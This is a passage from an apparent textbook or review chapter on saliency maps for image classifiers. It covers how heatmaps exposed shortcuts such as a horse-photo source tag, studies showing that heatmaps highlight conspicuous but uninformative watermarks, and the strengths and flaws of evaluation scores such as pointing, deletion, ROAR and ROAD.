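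On closer inspection, about a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had similar tags at the bottom. These photographs came from the same online collection of horse pictures, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, and the relevance in the corner vanished while the rest of its heatmap stayed the same. The same edit barely changed the neural network's output or heatmap. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car", which was correct, to "horse".

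This dependence extends beyond these single pictures to the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the share the network found.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a viewer can easily miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

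SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for every photograph of the class and shrinks it to a 20 by 20 grid, so that all the maps have the same size. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. If wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between maps i and j, and dᵢ is the sum of all links of map i, the links define a table called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W,

where W holds the links and D has the sums dᵢ on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that summarise the table, show how many groups there are. Each completely separate group contributes one eigenvalue of 0.

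If two heatmaps are bright at the hull and two at the pier, with a link of strength 1 within each pair and none between the pairs, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are rarely this separate. If a weak link of 0.1 joins one hull map to one pier map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, and the large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such jumps, using a normalised version of L, and then assigns each heatmap to a group.

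The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. Neither the photographs nor the network's heatmaps formed these groups, so the groups reflected how this classifier used the photographs.

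SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software padded wide or tall photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually a plain strip of blue. The network's aeroplane heatmaps fell into clearly separate groups, and in one group the relevance lay on the padding. Changing how the software padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

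The tag and the padding suited this method because each appeared in a predictable place in the frame. Piers appear at many positions and sizes, so heatmaps that highlight them might not form a group of their own. If a classifier used the same shortcut in every photograph of a class, the heatmaps would form only one group, and a person would have to recognise it as suspicious without another group to compare it with.

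### Watermarks that carried no information

The horse tag was bright on the heatmap of a classifier that had learned to use it, but a tag might also be bright on the heatmap of a classifier that had learned nothing from it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They placed a pale, translucent watermark near the top of some photographs and trained three kinds of network. For the first kind, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it was informative. For the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the label. The third kind never saw it in training.

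They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen picture of one class above a randomly chosen picture of the other. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with balanced watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
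| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The informative watermark therefore created a real shortcut. It raised performance while the watermark was linked to dogs and lowered it when that link disappeared.

Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps for every test photograph with and without the watermark, using five methods. One of these, Gradient SHAP, is a close relative of Integrated Gradients that relies on random sampling. They measured

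relative importance = (average importance of the watermark's pixels) / (average importance of all pixels),

where importance is the absolute value of the attribution. If the method ignores the watermark, the ratio should be about 1. For the cat photographs with a watermark, the averages were:

| Method | Informative in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
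| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same photographs scored between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge detector gave the watermark a ratio of 1.79. The highest ratios came from networks that had never been trained on the watermark and so could not have learned to associate it with either animal.

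Across all three kinds of network, whether the test photograph contained the watermark explained between 45 per cent (Deconvnet) and 67 per cent (LRP with the epsilon rule) of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained at most 3 per cent. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and in one version they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. A network trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the label. But for four of the five methods, the importance of lightness again depended mainly on how light the test picture was. The exception, Deconvnet, gave lightness extra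 importance only in networks for which lightness had been informative.

### Storing dark pixels as high numbers

The watermark is paler than the photograph underneath and has sharp edges. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour values, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant lightest. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on the new values performed almost identically. The watermark's edges were as sharp as before, but its pixels now had low values instead of high ones.

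For Gradient SHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of that area, however the network had been trained. Integrated Gradients showed the same drop for networks that had seen the watermark in training, and no clear change for the others. These maps therefore made the watermark less prominent than the same area of the plain photograph, even when the watermark was informative and the network demonstrably relied on it.

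The arithmetic is the same as for gradient times input. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the score rises by 1 for each unit of brightness, so the product is 0.8. After the inversion, the pixel has a value of 0.2 and the gradient is −1, so the product is −0.2. The network responds to the watermark exactly as before, but the absolute value of the attribution is a quarter as large. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, the inversion has the same effect as replacing a black baseline with a white one.

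Deconvnet and LRP with the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark extra importance after the inversion, which suggests that they respond more to its edges than to its pixel values. The two versions of LRP therefore gave opposite results on the same pictures. An analyst who used the epsilon rule might find or miss the watermark depending on how the software stores white.

### Does this undermine the horse finding?

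Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the horse tag, in case the highlighted feature merely happened to be both conspicuous and informative. The heatmap led someone to look in the corner, but the evidence that the classifier used the tag comes from separate tests. Removing the tag changed the label, and so did pasting it onto a picture of a car. Those results would hold even if the heatmap had highlighted the tag by chance.

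Some evidence also suggests that the tag's conspicuousness does not fully explain its brightness. The network's heatmap for the same tagged photograph highlighted the horse and rider instead. This is a weak control, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. The tag was also small, whereas Clark and colleagues' watermark covered 12 per cent of the picture.

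The watermark study used absolute values, which limits what it can show. An informative watermark should consistently count as evidence for "dog", while a balanced one might count slightly for "dog" in one picture and slightly against it in the next. Signed attributions could reveal this difference, which is lost when only absolute values are kept. The 3 per cent figure also covers test pictures without a watermark, whose ratios were close to 1 after either kind of training. The contrast is larger in the watermarked pictures alone. With the alpha-beta rule, for example, the average ratio for cats was 2.11 after informative training and 1.77 after balanced training.

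A watermark that is bright on a heatmap can affect the network even if it carries no information about the label. Networks that had never seen the watermark did worse when it appeared in the test pictures, with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.85 instead of 0.90, so some of its importance on their heatmaps may have been faithful. A network trained with the balanced watermark might also use those pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, which would make it a suppressor variable. The study therefore shows that a bright watermark is poor evidence that the network learned to associate it with the label, but not that the maps are unrelated to the network.

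Clark and colleagues tested five methods, all at their standard settings, on one kind of network, a small convolutional one. They did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. They accept that other networks might give better results, but point out that without a theory of when this happens, users would not know which heatmaps to trust.

The small differences between informative and balanced training would be hard to use in practice. The researchers could see them because they had trained matching networks and averaged over many photographs. An analyst with a single classifier sees a watermark about twice as bright as the rest of the picture, whichever kind of training was used.

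### Patches and markers that the maps located

Other experiments with planted shortcuts have had more encouraging results. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) added a red patch to 90 per cent of a set of small cat photographs and a blue patch to 90 per cent of the dog photographs. Their network classified 96.5 per cent of similar test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 54 per cent when they randomised the patch colours, so it had learned little besides those colours.

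In pictures of a cat with a red patch and a dog with a blue one, four gradient-based methods placed almost all the importance on the patch. In pictures of a dog with a green patch and a cat with a cyan one, they scattered the importance and gave the patch little of it. A green square is about as conspicuous as a red one, so conspicuousness alone can't easily explain the difference. The evidence is four displayed pictures, though, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not count how often the difference occurred.

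Their own method resembles SpRAy but groups pictures by the network's internal activations instead of by heatmaps. At each of four layers, it assigns a picture to the nearest of two or three typical activation patterns, and pictures with the same sequence of assignments form a group. In one group, 4,576 of 4,578 pictures had a blue patch, and in another, 4,567 of 4,572 had a red patch. Someone who knew nothing about the patches could have noticed this by looking through a few dozen pictures from each group.

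Birchfield trained one network with a white square in the corner of its car pictures and, as a control that bears directly on the watermark study, a second network without the square. The first network classified 98 per cent of test pictures correctly when the cars had the square and 63 per cent when they did not. For pictures with the square, the brightest point of its plain gradient map fell inside the square 96 per cent of the time, nearly as often as Grad-CAM's. For the second network, neither method's brightest point ever fell there.

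Clark and colleagues found the opposite for networks that had never seen their watermark, but they used different methods and a different measure. A watermark can be twice as important as the average pixel while the brightest point lies somewhere else. Birchfield's square was also tiny and opaque, and it sat in the extreme corner. Together, the results suggest that a heatmap can distinguish a learned shortcut from an ignored one in some settings, but an analyst can't use them to predict which settings those are.

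### Tags, stripes and blur that the user doesn't know about

In both of these planted-patch experiments, the researchers knew where to look. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered users who don't. In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays, and nobody has told her that it relies on a hospital tag.

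Researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In each task they linked one class to an artificial signal, either a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to pictures that it had not assigned to that class and counted how many switched to it. They called a network spurious if more than 85 per cent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for every signal and class.

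They compared heatmaps using SSIM, the measure of structural similarity from the randomisation tests. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. The results for the tag in the bone-age task were:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
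| Spurious network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps locate a visible tag when the network relies on it, but the second shows that they highlight the tag only somewhat less when the network does not use it. For dog breeds the plain gradient did even worse, as the normal network's maps were more similar to the ideal map of the tag (0.76) than the spurious network's were (0.71). These false alarms are consistent with the watermark study, and they also occurred with three methods that Clark and colleagues did not test: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad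 and Guided Backpropagation.

The last row matches the engineer's situation, where she has only X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The Guided Backpropagation result supports this directly, because the two networks' maps were almost the same. The other methods' maps were only weakly similar between the networks, but the engineer has no normal network for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

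All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Blur removes edges, so methods that favour edges may have little to highlight. Even if a map did highlight the background, a viewer would probably conclude that the network was using the scenery, because the map wouldn't show that the blur was what mattered.

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They looked at a dog-breed classifier's output and rated whether they would recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half of the conditions warned participants about possible spurious signals. When the classifier relied on such signals, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. With SmoothGrad maps the median was 3 in both cases, so the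 maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

Only one group gave spurious classifiers a median rating as low as 2. These participants had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. TCAV can therefore confirm a shortcut only if the user already suspects it.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible signal to make heatmaps of pictures that contain it, for the class it is linked to. For the boat classifier, this means making a heatmap for "boat" from a photograph that includes a pier. Heatmaps of boats on the open sea would not show whether the classifier relies on piers, however many the analyst made.

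### A shortcut missing from the photograph

A missing cue can cause an error. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. A viewer might conclude that something about this sheep resembled a cow, when the missing red square caused the error.

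Bacha and George therefore look for the cause in the training pictures. Their method first measures how much each training picture influenced the result for the test picture. If g_train and g_test are the gradients of the training loss with respect to the network's weights, for the two pictures, the influence score is

cos(g_train, g_test) = (g_train · g_test) / (‖g_train‖ · ‖g_test‖).

A score near 1 means that a training step on the training picture would also improve the result for the test picture, while a negative score means that the step would make it worse. The method then computes the gradient of this score with respect to the training picture's pixels and smooths it with SmoothGrad. The result is a heatmap of the training picture that shows which pixels affect its influence on the test picture.

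A boat classifier with one weight for the hull and one for the pier shows how this works. A training photograph of a boat with hull evidence h and pier evidence p has a loss gradient proportional to (h, p). A test photograph of a boat on a trailer has a hull but no pier, so its gradient is proportional to (1, 0). The influence score is then

h / √(h² + p²).

At h = p = 1, the score is 0.71, and its gradient is 0.35 for the hull and −0.35 for the pier. A fainter pier in the training photograph would make that photograph more useful for recognising the boat on the trailer. The pier therefore appears on this map even though the test photograph has no pier.

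In the sheep experiment, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps on those pictures highlighted the square instead of the animal. This exposed the shortcut without anyone having to suspect red squares. The method requires access to the training pictures, which a buyer of a finished classifier may not have.

Bacha and George also checked whether the highlighted pixels affect training. Using small photographs in ten classes, they kept only the 20 per cent of pixels most strongly highlighted in an influential training picture, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one more step. Across 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures, this lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average. Keeping a random 20 per cent of the pixels instead raised the loss by 0.083.

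Heatmaps on training pictures use the same kind of gradient as ordinary heatmaps, so they could also favour a red square simply because it is conspicuous. Bacha and George partly addressed this in a further experiment by varying the share of sheep pictures that had the square. As the share rose, the square received more importance and the network became worse at recognising sheep without it. The square looked the same throughout, so its appearance alone cannot explain the increase in importance.

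## How can a saliency map be scored without relying on how it looks?

People looking at a heatmap can judge only whether it is plausible, so researchers usually compare saliency methods by computing a score. The easiest scores to compute measure how well the map matches a box or outline someone drew around the object.

### Localisation scores

The pointing game checks whether the brightest pixel of the map falls inside the box around the object, and reports the share of pictures in which it does. A variant measures how much of the map's total brightness falls inside the box. Large objects collect more brightness by chance, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide this share by the share of the picture the object covers and call the result lift. An evenly bright map has a lift of 1. Intersection over union, or IoU, keeps only the pixels that are at least half as bright as the maximum, then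 divides the area they share with the box by the total area the two cover.

Suppose the boat's box covers 20 per cent of the photograph, and the classifier recognises boats almost entirely by the pier, which lies outside the box. A map with 90 per cent of its brightness on the pier and 10 per cent on the hull describes this classifier well, but its lift is only 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A map with the opposite proportions describes the classifier badly but has a lift of 4.5. It also passes the pointing game, which the accurate map fails. A localisation score is therefore a fair test of a saliency method only if the classifier uses the object, and users often want a saliency map in order to find out whether it does.

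Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe this problem and may have encountered it in their brain scans. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of tumour, covered a similar number of grid cells, but the maps' median lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. If the classifier uses the swelling, a faithful map will be bright outside the marked tumour. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation and did not test it by altering the swollen tissue.

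High scores can also mislead. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had the best pointing score of the eight older methods on these scans, at 30.7 per cent. But when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the last stage of the classifier, LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals. LayerCAM would therefore probably have pointed at the tumours almost as often for a classifier that could no longer recognise them.

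### Deletion and insertion

Pixel flipping scores a map using the classifier's output instead of a person's outline. Software replaces the map's highest-ranked pixels a few at a time and reruns the classifier after each step. *RISE* (2018) turned this idea into two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the full picture, removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the class-probability curve. If the map is good, the probability falls quickly, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

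Let the photograph consist of four equal regions. The pier adds 0.5 to the probability of "boat", the hull 0.3, the water 0.1 and the sky nothing. Two maps that rank the regions differently then give these curves:

| Ranking in the map | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pier, hull, water, sky | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Hull, pier, water, sky | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.29 | 0, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.61 |

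The first map scores better on both measures, although it would fail the pointing game. The two measures must agree here because the regions contribute independently and the two areas always add up to 0.9.

Deletion and insertion scores can disagree when regions interact. In the earlier toy model, either the hull or the pier is enough for a score of 1. Suppose two maps both rank the pier first, but one ranks the hull second and the other ranks it last. Their deletion areas are 0.375 and 0.875, respectively. Their insertion areas are both 0.875, because restoring the pier immediately brings back the full score, so insertion doesn't reveal that the second map missed the hull. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raises a related objection to deletion: when two features are redundant, whichever is removed first looks useless.

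How widely a map spreads importance also affects its deletion and insertion scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps because they restore more secondary information early.

### Retraining on damaged pictures

As with an occlusion map, the probability of "boat" may fall because the pier is gone or because the grey patch makes the picture unlike anything in the training set. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of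 the information needed to label the pictures therefore remained, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining into their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR makes a saliency map for every training and test photograph, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered photographs. The more the new network's accuracy falls, the better the map. They tested 18 versions of saliency methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. They also ran two controls that don't use the original network, a random ranking and an edge detector.

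The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets, however many pixels the researchers removed. They also did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either, and its averaging sometimes made a map's score worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel has a gradient of 2 in one copy and −2 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 4.

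The first group of methods may still find features that matter to the original model. Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were related to the label. They ranked the 12 unrelated features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until they reached the four related features. But all 16 features contained the same noise, so the original model could use the 12 unrelated features to subtract noise from the other four, as the classifier in the earlier haze example did. The quick fall would then correctly show that this model depended on the unrelated features.

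ROAR thus measures whether the removed pixels held information that a new network can't find elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues object that this can penalise a correct map. Suppose a classifier relies on piers, a correct map highlights them, and ROAR removes every pier from the training pictures. The new network can learn to recognise hulls instead and do just as well, so ROAR would give the map a poor score.

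### Information in the shape of the holes

A retrained network can also infer the label from the shape of the removed region. If a saliency method always removes a boat-shaped region from pictures of boats, the network can learn to recognise the grey shape left behind. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on only the pattern of removed and remaining pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With patterns from one smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full pictures.

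They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the pattern of holes and x′ the altered picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how well the retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the holes. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero when the network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, as with a flat fill colour. A random ranking makes holes that carry no information about the class, which may help explain why it beat common methods in ROAR.

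Rong and colleagues therefore fill in the missing pixels less conspicuously. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise is added. When several adjacent pixels are missing, the software solves for all of them together.

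Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a flat colour and retrained the classifier, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. Of the four methods they plotted, one was worst in one order and best in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so the researchers dropped the retraining. Scoring one method then took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

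Better agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, smoothing a map improved its ROAR score until it was about as good as Grad-CAM's. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a map marks every second pixel of a hull for removal, a network can still recognise the hull from the pixels that remain, whereas a blurry map leads to the whole hull being removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects. ROAD also has trouble with large regions, since filling in a missing pier by blending the pixels around it produces a smooth smear rather than a harbour without a pier.

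### Planting the answer in the data

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data for which they know what the classifier must use. In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared maps across networks trained so that a feature should matter more to one than to another. They found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained this way need not use the intended feature if another one predicts the label equally well.

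They remove that freedom by changing the labels. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species, took two species at a time and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the bird could predict them. They then altered part of every picture with one of the new labels, using a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network can do much better than 50 per cent on new pictures only by using the alteration. The score is

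share of attribution = (sum of |sᵢ| in the altered region) / (sum of |sᵢ| in the whole picture),

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. For pictures without the alteration, the same region counts, because the network may use its absence as evidence.

Of 100 networks, 70 classified more than 95 per cent of test pictures correctly, so the share of attribution on the alteration should have been close to 1 for those 70. None of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but where the alteration covered 40 per cent of the picture, it placed only 69 per cent of the attribution there on average. The maps often located a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. As the networks learned to rely on the alteration during training, the share usually rose only slightly or erratically.

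A second experiment kept some of the original link between bird and label. If 80 per cent of the labels stay the same, a classifier that uses only the bird can reach at most 80 per cent accuracy, while one that uses only the alteration can reach 100 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The alteration therefore adds 50 points if it is considered first and at least 20 if it is considered after the bird. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points above guessing, or 70 per cent of the credit. SHAP is designed to approximate this division of credit, but even its maps matched the expected range only for watermarks.

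Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method on a network trained to rely on a known feature before using the method to interpret a real classifier. For the boat photograph, one could shuffle the labels "boat" and "no boat", paste a pier into every picture now labelled "boat", train a network on these pictures and check whether the method highlights the pier. A method that passes could still fail on an ordinary classifier, which may combine many weaker cues.

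### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses entirely computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a beak, the researchers can render the scene again without it instead of painting over it. They also included birds with missing parts in the training pictures, so such a bird is not new to the network.

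The importance of a part is the fall in the class score when that part disappears. A correctness score then compares this ranking with the map's ranking:

correctness = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation).

Suppose the true order is beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, and the map swaps the beak and the tail. The rank correlation is 0.6, so the correctness is 0.8. A map unrelated to the true order would average 0.5.

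Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and all of them were weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important areas but could not reliably show their relative importance. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another. Among the methods that work on any of the three standard networks, Integrated Gradients did best on average, although it had done poorly in ROAR.

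The removals here are realistic, but the score still measures each part as if it acted alone, so two redundant parts count as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and note that their pictures lack some of the difficulties of real photographs.

### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examines how much the choice of replacement matters in medical images. The study used 1,022 breast MRI scans, 116 of them for testing, and a vision transformer that labelled each scan as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It compared four ways to remove a patch: painting it black, painting it white, giving it the darkest value in that scan, and leaving it out of the transformer's attention calculation, which requires no replacement colour.

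The deletion areas for some of the methods were as follows, with lower values better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Left out of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, scaled by gradients. When patches were replaced with black ones, even the best map barely beat a random order, probably because black patches disrupted the network wherever they were. Someone who used only this test might conclude that all the maps were worthless. Leaving patches out of attention instead gave a gap of 0.176 between the random order and the two best methods. Those two methods also swapped ranks depending on how patches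 were removed.

The study prefers this last option because it removes a patch completely without adding an artificial colour. That is a good reason, though the network may still behave unusually when many patches are missing. The clear separation between methods is weaker support, since a biased test can also produce it.

A second pitfall is scoring maps on a single class when some of them are not specific to any class. Raw attention weights, for example, give the same map for "malignant" as for "benign", which puts them at an unfair disadvantage to Grad-CAM. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* therefore averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512 and worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from being computed for the class being scored.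 The study covers only one task and one network, which classified 57 per cent of the test scans correctly.

### Seventeen maps against a random one

Kuturin and colleagues wanted maps that could serve as evidence when someone is accused of submitting an AI-generated review photograph because a detector flagged it. They tested fifteen methods and two controls that don't use the detector: a blob in the centre of the picture and an edge map. For each of the seventeen, they blurred the highest-ranked regions first and measured how much further the detector's score fell, on average, than it did with a random map. A map passed if the 95 per cent interval for this difference lay entirely above zero.

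On 200 photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place, twelve of the seventeen maps passed. On 60 fully generated pictures, eight did. Neither control passed on either set. Some of the results were:

| Map | Advantage, edited | Advantage, generated | Brightest point in edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 60.5% |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 42.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 30.0% |
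| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 17.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 9.8% |
| Edge map (control) | 0.015 | −0.037 | 65.0% |
| Centre blob (control) | 0.037 | −0.058 | 56.0% |

The edge map had the best pointing score of any map that worked on all the edited photographs, although blurring what it highlighted had no clear effect on the detector. Edits tend to be objects near the middle of the picture, so a map can highlight them without using any information about the detector. The target regions were also imprecise. Each one marked where the editing tool was supposed to make a change, but for one of the three tools, a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the target region.

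Occlusion's lead in the blurring test is less impressive than it looks, because occlusion maps are made by blurring patches and recording the fall in score. The results also depend on the detector. Kuturin and colleagues first tested a version that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map beat the random one. On that version, replacing regions with the average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of methods. They did not repeat this check on the final detector, and they stress that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

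Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on the breast scans, but no version of it beat a random map in this study. Both studies applied saliency methods to vision transformers, so a user can't choose a method just by looking up which one did best on a similar network.

### Do the scores agree?

Different tests often give conflicting results. One of Kuturin and colleagues' own methods passed the blurring test on both sets of pictures but overlapped the edited regions less well than a random map. A compact map can also point accurately to an object but cover little of the box around it when that box is large. In the ordinary photographs used by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, objects covered 44 per cent of the picture on average. Their method scored 94.7 per cent in the pointing game, against 88.2 per cent for Grad-CAM++, but its IoU was only 26.1 per cent, against 42.8 per cent for Grad-CAM++.

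Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability measures from psychological testing to such scores. They found that the scores could be inconsistent from one map to the next and that small differences in the calculation could change them significantly. They concluded that rankings of saliency methods can be untrustworthy. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, compared methods and measures experimentally and concluded that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and do not provide a fair or meaningful comparison.

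Some disagreement between scores is legitimate. Rong and colleagues point out that a method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, which would improve its score when the least important pixels are removed first but not when the most important are. A user who wants to know whether the pier is unimportant could reasonably prefer a different map from a user who wants to find the strongest evidence.

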